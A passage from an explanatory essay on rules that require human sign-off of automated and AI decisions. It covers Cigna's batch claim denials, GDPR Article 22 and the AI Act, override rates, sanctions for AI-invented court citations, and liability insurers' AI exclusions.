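where V is the number of items, L here is the reviewer time each one needs (not the loss from an error), and C is the reviewer time available. If a proper look at a PxDx claim takes five minutes, 300,000 claims need 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 78 doctors for two months. A regulator could run this check with the number of denials and the hours on the payroll, without judging a single medical decision.

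Naito developed the formula for places such as patent offices, where outsiders control how much work arrives. An insurer has more control, because it can choose to deny fewer claims. But Naito also cites evidence that applies more widely. When patent examiners get promotions that reduce their hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

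### When a European decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

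Article 22 covers decisions that are *solely* automated, but an organisation can't escape it just by having an employee click "approve". In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The person has to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's result without any real influence over it doesn't count as human involvement.

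An Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test in April 2023 in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because it hadn't explained the staff's qualifications. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the idea into statute by treating a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", although it also allows more automated decisions than before.

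In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Banks use the score to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a rejected applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision to explain.

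The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The ruling was therefore based on what determined the outcome rather than on who formally made the decision. By that standard, and by the authorities' guidelines, Cigna's batches would probably count as automated decisions despite the doctors' signatures. But if one of Article 22's exceptions applied, Cigna could have openly automated the decisions and provided the safeguards instead of having doctors make them.

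### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act covers a wider set of risks. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

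Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it, but awareness may not help much. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists did badly when the AI was wrong, and Naito cites research in which explaining an AI's output to people often failed to reduce the bias.

For most systems, the act doesn't require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. This duty is more specific than any in the American insurance laws above, but it sets no minimum time for either person's review.

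The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained how to do the overseer's job or who should have it, and that the systems penalise the person who is meant to be able to override them. There is no enforcement record to test that complaint against, because the first start date is still a year away.

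### Reading an override rate

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, introduced in 2014, is one of the best-known examples of nominal human control. When someone registered as unemployed, a clerk at the job centre asked 24 questions and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned the person to one of three profiles. The profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, had access to the fewest programmes. The clerk could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported official figures showing that clerks did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Researchers blamed a lack of time, fear of supervisors and faith in the computer's objectivity. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis for the profiling.

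A rate that low looks like proof of rubber-stamping, but the same figure can come from very different reviewers. These invented examples show what could happen to 1,000 results:

| Reviewer | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful, with a good machine | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Inattentive, with a poor machine | 200 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 195 |
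| Meddling, with a good machine | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 11 |

To tell these reviewers apart, an independent expert could decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the machine's answer.

In Poland, the low override rate probably did mean that clerks were deferring to the computer. It's unlikely that 24 questions put more than 99% of people in the profile that an attentive counsellor would have chosen. But the rate may understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who wanted a different profile could have recorded an answer differently, and the computer wouldn't have counted that as an override.

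Appeals are another source of evidence, but a biased one. After the PxDx story, the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about its denials of prior authorization outside its commercial plans. ProPublica reported that about 80% of the appealed denials were reversed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the figure doesn't show that 80% of all denials were wrong. But when few people appeal, a low number of reversals wouldn't show that the denials were right.

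Override rates also depend on the employer's instructions. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted its staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its algorithm had predicted. Under such a target, a low override rate mostly reflects staff following instructions. For PxDx, the time per claim is stronger evidence than an override rate would be, because no doctor can assess a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, even if the denial is correct.

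### Ben Green's objection

The most developed case against these laws comes from Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and government, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell which is which. Green also argued that the policies, by assuming people can provide this oversight, make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision, and that human gets the blame if something goes wrong, as in a moral crumple zone.

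Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan.

The PxDx case supports much of this argument, although it involved a company rather than a government. A former Cigna official who helped devise the system told ProPublica that staff had worried about a legal grey zone, but that the legal department had approved the idea. The department probably could not have approved it without doctors' signatures. The rule requiring a doctor didn't stop Cigna from automating denials, and it made those denials look like medical decisions.

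But the same rule also gave the patients grounds to sue. Their claims for unpaid benefits failed because, as Cigna describes the ruling, nothing in their plans required it to cover the tests. Their surviving claims rest on the fact that the plans promised, and California law required, that a doctor would make the decision. If the plans and the law had allowed software to refuse payment, the patients might have had no claims left. A legal duty to have a person decide can therefore help patients even when that person's review adds nothing, provided that courts look at what the reviewer did.

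Another reply is that flawed review may still be better than none, as it seems to have been at Michigan's unemployment agency. Green could answer that the state should never have used such a system. That answer is reasonable because the state's human reviewers were often wrong too.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept many of Green's premises. They cite his work on situations in which people can't provide the oversight asked of them, and warn that bad oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think better design can often fix this. They define oversight as a deliberate activity carried out by people assigned and trained for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature alone would not count as effective oversight.

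They set out three ways for oversight to be effective, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots and corrects bad outputs. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The insurance laws call for at least error detection, but they mostly regulate who signs.

Gaube and colleagues also divide the work into several layers. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, another might look for patterns across thousands of cases and change the system, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules. Someone reviewing PxDx denials as a group could have found the tests whose denials were often reversed on appeal and corrected any mistake in the list once for everybody. That would have done more good than having a doctor spend a few extra seconds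 on each claim.

This layer also needs protection from the employer's interests. Cigna looked at the system as a whole when it considered the nerve test in 2014. It acknowledged in its presentation that the denials would create "a negative customer experience", but added the test to the list anyway. The framework can describe where an overseer should sit and what they should look for, but an insurer that profits from wrong denials has little reason to appoint a good one. Only an outside regulator, or damages large enough to outweigh the savings, would change that.

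Lawmakers have also taken up Green's worry about blame. According to Manatt Health, a 2026 California bill, AB 2575, would stop AI developers and the organisations using their systems from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. The Cigna directors have fared better than most people in moral crumple zones. Although their names were on the denial letters, the patients in the California case sued only the company.

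## Lawyers' signatures on court filings

Cigna's doctors risked little by signing denials they hadn't read, but an American lawyer who signs a court filing can face a public fine, a suspension or the loss of the client's case. The other side's lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and some are easy to find. If an AI system invents a court decision, anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes that it doesn't exist. So if personal liability makes people read what they sign, it should do so here.

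### What Rule 11 requires

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign, in their own name, each paper a party files in a civil case in a US federal trial court (Richmond 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike out an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the filing has no improper purpose, its legal arguments have a basis in the law, and its factual claims have supporting evidence. The signer promises to have made a reasonable effort to check the filing, not that it is correct. A lawyer who cites a decision without looking it up will struggle to show that effort.

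A judge who finds a breach may impose a sanction, such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's costs, but it must be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, though a judge can act without waiting. The court can't fine a client for a lawyer's baseless legal argument, so the lawyer, and often the firm, must pay. Appeals courts and state courts have similar powers and imposed some of the penalties below.

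Software can't be an attorney of record, so the rule will keep a person signing however good AI gets. But the rule doesn't require that person to be skilled at checking, since people with no legal training may sign their own filings. It ensures the court has someone to hold responsible, which fits the liability explanation fairly closely.

### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became famous through a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to Avianca's request to dismiss the claim. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the reply. LoDuca hadn't read the decisions it cited, and at least six of them didn't exist. When the airline and the court asked about these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions,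 which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalized them partly because they had defended the fake opinions instead of promptly admitting the mistake. LoDuca had signed the filing because the court's rules required it, but he hadn't checked it.

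### More than 2,300 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the *AI Hallucination Cases* database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material made up by AI, usually fake citations, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The earlier totals below come from NPR (2025), freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing*, Charlotin's own page and Vaquill, a legal data company. The monthly averages are approximate.

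| Date | Cases listed | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---:|---:|
| July 2025 | 206 | – |
| January 2026 | about 700 | 80 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 190 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 150 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 100 |

Most of the people caught aren't lawyers. In Vaquill's count of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

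The count could rise even if the threat of sanctions had not failed. This would happen if more lawyers used AI and were as careful as before, or if judges and opponents started looking up citations they used to take on trust. The count also depends on Charlotin's own searches and on the cases people send in. The database leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and some do get through. Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia appeals court throwing out an order in which a judge had sided with a party that seemingly relied on fake cases.

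The count is also poor evidence that sanctions have started to work. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. Recording delays probably explain some of this decline. Subtracting these figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only about 700 in January, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of the older cases later. He will presumably find more from this autumn too.

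Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. If so, lawyers are getting into less trouble but not necessarily reading any more than before. The evidence on models is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 of the citations they produced. The share that was invented or attached to the wrong case fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The study did not test 2026 models, so Charlotin may still be right about this year.

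The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In October, 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). A lawyer has to read the decision to catch that kind of error.

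### How often does it happen?

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* puts the rate at about one in 41,000 cases. American courts had received roughly 40 million cases since January 2023, and Charlotin had listed about 955 American cases at the time. By the article's own account, that includes only the errors somebody caught. The estimate also divides by all cases, including those in which nobody used AI. Nobody knows how many cases involved AI or what share of the errors courts caught, but if people used AI in a tenth of the cases, the rate among those would be one in 4,100, and if courts also caught only a tenth of the errors, it would be one in 410.

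Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each has an independent 1.23% chance of being fake, the best rate in the ChatGPT experiment. About 22% of unchecked briefs would then contain at least one fake. At GPT-5.1's rate, about 74% would. If lawyers habitually filed ChatGPT's citations unread, there would be far more than 587 lawyers' cases in almost four years, unless courts missed nearly all of them. So either most lawyers who use AI check the citations (or use tools that invent fewer), or most fakes go unnoticed. I'd guess the first explains more of the low count, since opponents do look up cases, but I can't confirm that from the data.

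### What a lawyer stands to lose

Vaquill found a dollar figure for fines, the other side's legal fees, or both in 158 of the 587 lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The largest sum was $110,204 in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court found that the lawyers had deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support.

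In one of the milder cases, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered a three-hour course on AI and still granted part of the motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In a lawsuit covered in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ended the case as a sanction, which can hurt the client as much as the lawyer who signed the filing. The judge also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the fake citations.

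The median payment is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose checking the 20 citations takes an hour worth $300. With a 22% chance of a fake and a $3,000 penalty, the expected penalty for skipping the check is $660 times the chance of getting caught. Checking would pay only if that chance were nearly one in two. Most listed lawyers had to pay less than $3,000. But if lost clients, a suspension and an embarrassing search result bring the total cost of getting caught to $30,000, checking pays once the chance of getting caught reaches about one in 20.

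Judges often go easier on lawyers who admit their mistakes. The Fifth Circuit, which imposed a $2,500 sanction in *Fletcher v. Experian*, wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This is sensible because a court needs to know quickly which of the cited cases are fake. But it makes the penalty depend partly on how well the lawyer apologises, not only on whether they read the filing.

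Courts sometimes consider whether a lawyer had a fair chance to check a filing. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, said the filing had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The decision avoids making the local counsel a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, but it could encourage firms to send filings to local counsel late.

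### After the first warning

The best evidence that the deterrent fails comes from lawyers who already knew they were in trouble. In a New York mortgage appeal, a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that didn't exist. In the reply brief, the lawyer admitted "a serious error" and cited more nonexistent cases, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Masnick reports a similar failure in June 2026 by lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, whose corrected brief contained further fakes. These lawyers had an unusually strong reason to read the second document before signing it. Still, these cases made the news because they were so bad, and a lawyer who fixed everything wouldn't have.

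Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer, who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. When the lawyer learned that a filing contained made-up quotations, they deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what the filing said about the cases. The court made the lawyer pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. Sanctions may well be encouraging firms to write policies, but a policy can protect the firm without making the signer read the cited cases.

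Liu and colleagues quote courts that raised their penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." Those judges see the failures, not the briefs that lawyers checked more carefully after reading about *Mata*. Nobody seems to have compared the same lawyers' or firms' filings before and after a sanction, so an experiment on accountable reviewers would be a better test than a list of sanctioned lawyers.

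Small firms may find it hardest to respond to the threat of sanctions. The blogger laoujin (2026) repeats a figure that 90% of sanctioned filings come from solo lawyers or small firms (*Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*). Lawyers at large firms sign under the same rule but have research databases and junior colleagues to check citations. If the figure is right, time and tools could matter more than the threat of punishment, but that also depends on what share of all filings small firms produce.

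### Should lawyers have to certify that they checked?

In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered that a human check any filing that used AI against print reporters or traditional legal databases. American judges have since issued more than 100 orders on AI, from disclosure requirements to bans, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule but declined to adopt it.

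The American Bar Association, a national membership body, applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. Lawyers must understand the technology's risks and check its output, and managers must set clear policies for their firms. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. The British audit regulator also lets people check less when a tool has proved reliable.

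LexBlog argues that new rules are unnecessary because lawyers already answer for the mistakes of typists and junior colleagues, and the same duty covers AI. I find this mostly convincing for lawyers. A fake citation can already breach Rule 11, and the American audit rule suggests that adding another formality has little effect on people who are already liable.

Another weakness of rules about AI *use* is that people may not notice they are using it. In November 2026, it emerged that an English prosecutor had cited an invented case in the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the case apparently came from an AI answer during an internet search. A lawyer in that position could honestly certify that they hadn't used AI.

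The newer proposals avoid this by focusing on citations. Demir reports that the State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed making signers state that their citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes court rules that already require filers to verify that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The docket number suggests these rules are Florida's. Requiring such a statement might help people without lawyers most, because they often don't know that AI makes cases up, but they may still have no affordable way to check.

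Software could take over some of that work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had an agent built on GPT-5 look for them. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its flags were correct. It reliably caught citations to cases that didn't exist but was much worse at catching wrong page numbers. A court could sensibly use software to check that the cases cited in every filing exist, and leave lawyers to establish what those cases decided.

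### Garfield.Law

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to pursue small unpaid debts. The SRA called it the first AI-based law firm it had approved. Garfield had about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

The SRA made named solicitors responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The client must approve each step before the system takes it, and the firm monitors the system, overseeing claims more closely during the launch phase. A client who knows no law may therefore approve a step that the responsible solicitor has not read. Garfield must also carry at least the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of every law firm.

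The SRA dealt with invented cases by barring the system from proposing case law, which it considers a high-risk area for language models. Legal Era, which reports the ban, also says that the firm doesn't advise on whether a claim is likely to succeed. In the earlier formula, the ban lowers e, the chance of an error, and sticking to small debts limits L, the loss from one. The solicitors are still liable, but there is less risk for their liability to guard against. This seems a better use of regulation than adding a second promise to a filing that somebody has already signed, at least for work as routine as chasing an invoice.

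It is hard to say whether it has worked, because neither the SRA nor the firm appears to have published how many claims the system has handled, how often a solicitor corrected its work, or whether any client has complained. Four solicitors could read every letter while the firm is small. If it grows to thousands of claims, they will have to rely on samples, and the SRA will need those figures to know whether the samples are enough.

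## What liability insurers exclude and require

Garfield.Law and many of the professionals in the earlier cases have to carry liability insurance. If insurers refused to cover AI work that nobody had checked, they could keep a reviewer in place even where no statute required one. There is little public evidence that insurers already do this, though people often say they do, especially in medicine. The exclusions that American insurers have filed since 2025 mostly remove cover for losses from AI whether or not a person reviewed its output.

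### How an insurer could require a reviewer

Liability insurance pays the damages a policyholder owes to other people, up to a limit, and usually the cost of defending against the claim. An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from the policy. An insurer could exclude losses from AI but restore cover for output that a person had approved. It could also make review a condition of cover, so a hospital would be uninsured for a scan reported by software alone. Less strictly, it could charge lower premiums to firms that have reviewers. It could also ask about review on the application form, and a false answer may later give it grounds to refuse a claim.

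A premium discount for human review would affect a firm very differently from a rule making review a condition of cover. In the opening example, reviewing an item costs $10 and prevents an average of $1.20 in losses. An insurer that pays for every error would have no good reason to cut the premium by more than $1.20 an item, so the firm would save money by giving up the discount and doing without the reviewer.

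If review is a condition of cover, a firm that drops the reviewer could lose all its insurance for the work. That risk adds to S, the value of having an accountable signer. If the insurer accepts a signature as proof of review, signing without checking protects the firm as well as a careful review does.

Coverage also depends on the type of policy. General liability insurance covers injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copying in adverts. Professional liability insurance (also called errors and omissions or, in medicine, malpractice insurance) covers claims over faulty advice and services. Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and attacks. According to Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, wrong advice from a model may still be a professional liability loss. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that cover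 usually depends on what the claimant alleges, not on the technology involved.

A signer's mistakes therefore belong mostly under professional liability insurance, but the best-documented AI exclusions are for general liability.

### The three ISO endorsements

Most older policies don't mention AI, so insurers have covered its mistakes by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers worry that large numbers of claims could arrive together. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could pass thousands of defective items before anyone noticed.

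The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it made three endorsements, or policy amendments, available for its general liability program, and insurers can choose whether to attach them. The broadest endorsement, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system able to create "content or responses" (text reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

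None of the three restores cover when a person has reviewed the output, or mentions review at all.

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot which bolts to use for a balcony railing. The site manager checks the answer, misses that the bolts are too short, and approves it. A year after the job ends, the railing gives way and a visitor's injuries lead to a $400,000 claim. If a court finds that the injury arose out of the chatbot's answer, the endorsements would work like this:

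| Endorsement | What it removes | The railing claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury under a general liability policy | Not covered |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury under a general liability policy | Still covered |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate products and completed operations cover | Not covered there |

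CG 40 48 would matter if the builder had also used AI for a brochure that copied a rival's pictures. CG 35 08 amends the cover for finished work and products (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). It wouldn't affect a claim for an accident while the railing was going up, because that would fall under the general liability policy.

The site manager's approval doesn't change any of these results, and it matters little that the builder used AI for only one decision. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is just one of the causes.

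Because the exclusion removes cover, a builder who keeps using AI would have to pay the $400,000 if the accident happened. The builder therefore has more reason to pay for a careful check, which can still prevent the accident, but gains nothing from a signature alone. The builder could also avoid an uninsured loss by no longer using AI for this kind of decision.

The builder might still try to recover the money by arguing that the injury arose from the manager's careless check, which the policy still covers. The AI endorsements don't expressly exclude claims for negligent supervision and monitoring, whereas the assault exclusion that ISO issued in the same batch does. Courts are also supposed to read exclusions narrowly, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* points out.

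The argument may well fail, since the chatbot supplied the wrong answer. According to Insurance Journal, there was still no leading court case on these exclusions in July 2026. If the argument succeeded, a firm whose reviewer missed the error would be covered, while a firm without a reviewer would not.

### Berkley's exclusion covers bad oversight too

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. It applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026).

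Because the exclusion includes the word "alleged", a claimant's assertion might be enough to trigger it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Berkley also defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, including predictions and recommendations. This definition would probably cover software that scores mammograms or flags unusual transactions in a company's books, as well as chatbots.

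ISO's wording leaves some room to argue about human negligence, but Berkley's exclusion also applies to failures of oversight. According to Insurance Journal's summary, the excluded matters include a policyholder's failure to identify AI content from a third party, its own procedures for AI, and breaches of its legal duties when using AI.

Suppose an outside researcher sends a law firm a memo containing a court decision that AI invented, and the partner who signs the filing doesn't notice. The firm couldn't easily get around Berkley's exclusion by blaming the partner, because the exclusion also applies to failing to notice. The partner would still answer to the court and the client, but the firm might have no insurance for the claim.

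Other insurers use similarly broad terms. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI, and urges clients to negotiate. Jones Day suggests asking for exceptions for incidental uses of AI and for traditional risks such as negligence. Its list doesn't include an exception for work that a qualified person has reviewed, though a client could ask for one.

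Negotiated wording might not prevent disputes either. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* points out that the brokers, claims handlers and judges who deal with these policies usually aren't experts on how AI systems work.

### How common are the exclusions?

Insurers generally file new wording with state regulators. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Every state except Minnesota had at least one, and 2,369 were already in force.

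Regulators have rarely objected to insurers' requests to exclude AI. CSIS cites a report in The Information that they had approved more than 80% of them. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, gives a lower approval rate of just over 41% for filings in the first months of the year, but a rejection rate below 1%. Many of the filings neither approved nor rejected may have been awaiting a decision.

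These numbers count filings, not policies sold. Insurers often file wording to keep it available, then add it only to the policies of customers they consider risky. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but said publicly that it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

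George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, forecast that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo sells insurance for generative AI, so it benefits when customers lose their existing cover.

Insurers also have commercial reasons not to exclude AI, since a customer who uses it every day may prefer a rival's policy that covers it. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, reported "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions could create confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it too has an interest in policies that customers want to buy.

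The exclusions could become more common, though. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* announced plans to add generative AI exclusions to its standard policies for small businesses and farms in 2026. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

The exclusions are too recent to explain most of the sign-offs in the earlier cases. The rules on mammograms and engineers' seals, for example, are decades older. The risk of losing cover more plausibly explains why a firm might hesitate to give new work to AI.

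### Do professional policies require human review?

The best-known claim that liability and sign-off rules, rather than AI capability, keep people in the review loop is about radiology. Mousa makes it in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published by the magazine Works in Progress. The central evidence is a sentence from a malpractice policy, which covers only interpretations "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician" and pays nothing for diagnoses that software makes by itself. Dark Daily, a news site for medical laboratories, repeats this evidence.

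That would be a true condition of cover, and "reviewed" seems to require more than a signature. But Dark Daily doesn't name the insurer or the policy, so readers can't tell whether the wording is standard or one company's choice. Dark Daily also mentions a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion", which is different because a doctor's review wouldn't restore cover under an exclusion like Berkley's.

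Other evidence from medicine suggests that insurers differ in how they treat AI. The insurance broker EPIC (2026) reviewed dozens of healthcare policies issued over five years and found that most didn't mention AI. Some excluded technology failures in general. The chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and would still defend a doctor if AI had played a role in a claim. She added that some other insurers were introducing special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI. Doctronic's malpractice policy covers its AI.

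Commentators often recommend review without citing a rule that requires it. For example, an adviser quoted by the insurance broker Burns & Wilcox calls "hands-on physician oversight" extremely important, which is sensible advice but not a term of any policy.

The evidence about engineers is even weaker. A guide on the website of a radio station, KBEW 98 Country, treats AI-drafted specifications that a licensed engineer reviews, revises and seals as safer than work that gets minimal review. This may be a reasonable guess about which claims insurers will dispute, but it isn't policy wording, and Berkley's exclusion makes no exception for sealed drawings.

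The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, says in its guidance on lawyers, accountants and architects that professional liability policies generally don't distinguish between claims that involve generative AI and those that don't.

The association suggests that insurers wanting to limit this cover could pay for a person's failure to notice an AI error but not for a fault in the firm's own software. If an accountant approved a tax return with an AI mistake in it, the insurer could cover the accountant's failure to notice it. But if the software had sent the return by itself, the insurer could call the mistake a software fault and refuse to pay. The firm's cyber policy might not pay either, unless it covered wrong advice as well as breaches.

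Under such wording, the firm would need a reviewer so that a software error would count as a human error and be insured. The reviewer would be useful even if they caught no errors, though the insurer might contest a claim if it discovered that they never checked the work. The association offers this only as an example of what an underwriter could decide to cover.

An insurer could reach a similar result without adding new wording to the policy. Professional policies cover professional services, and an insurer might argue that sending out a machine's answer unread isn't a professional service. A policyholder would reply that the policy is meant to cover careless work.

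None of this guidance sets a separate rule for audits. But professional policies are private contracts, so some may contain stricter conditions that outsiders never see. Big “I”'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* warns law firms that their policies may already have AI exclusions they haven't noticed.

### Questions on the application form

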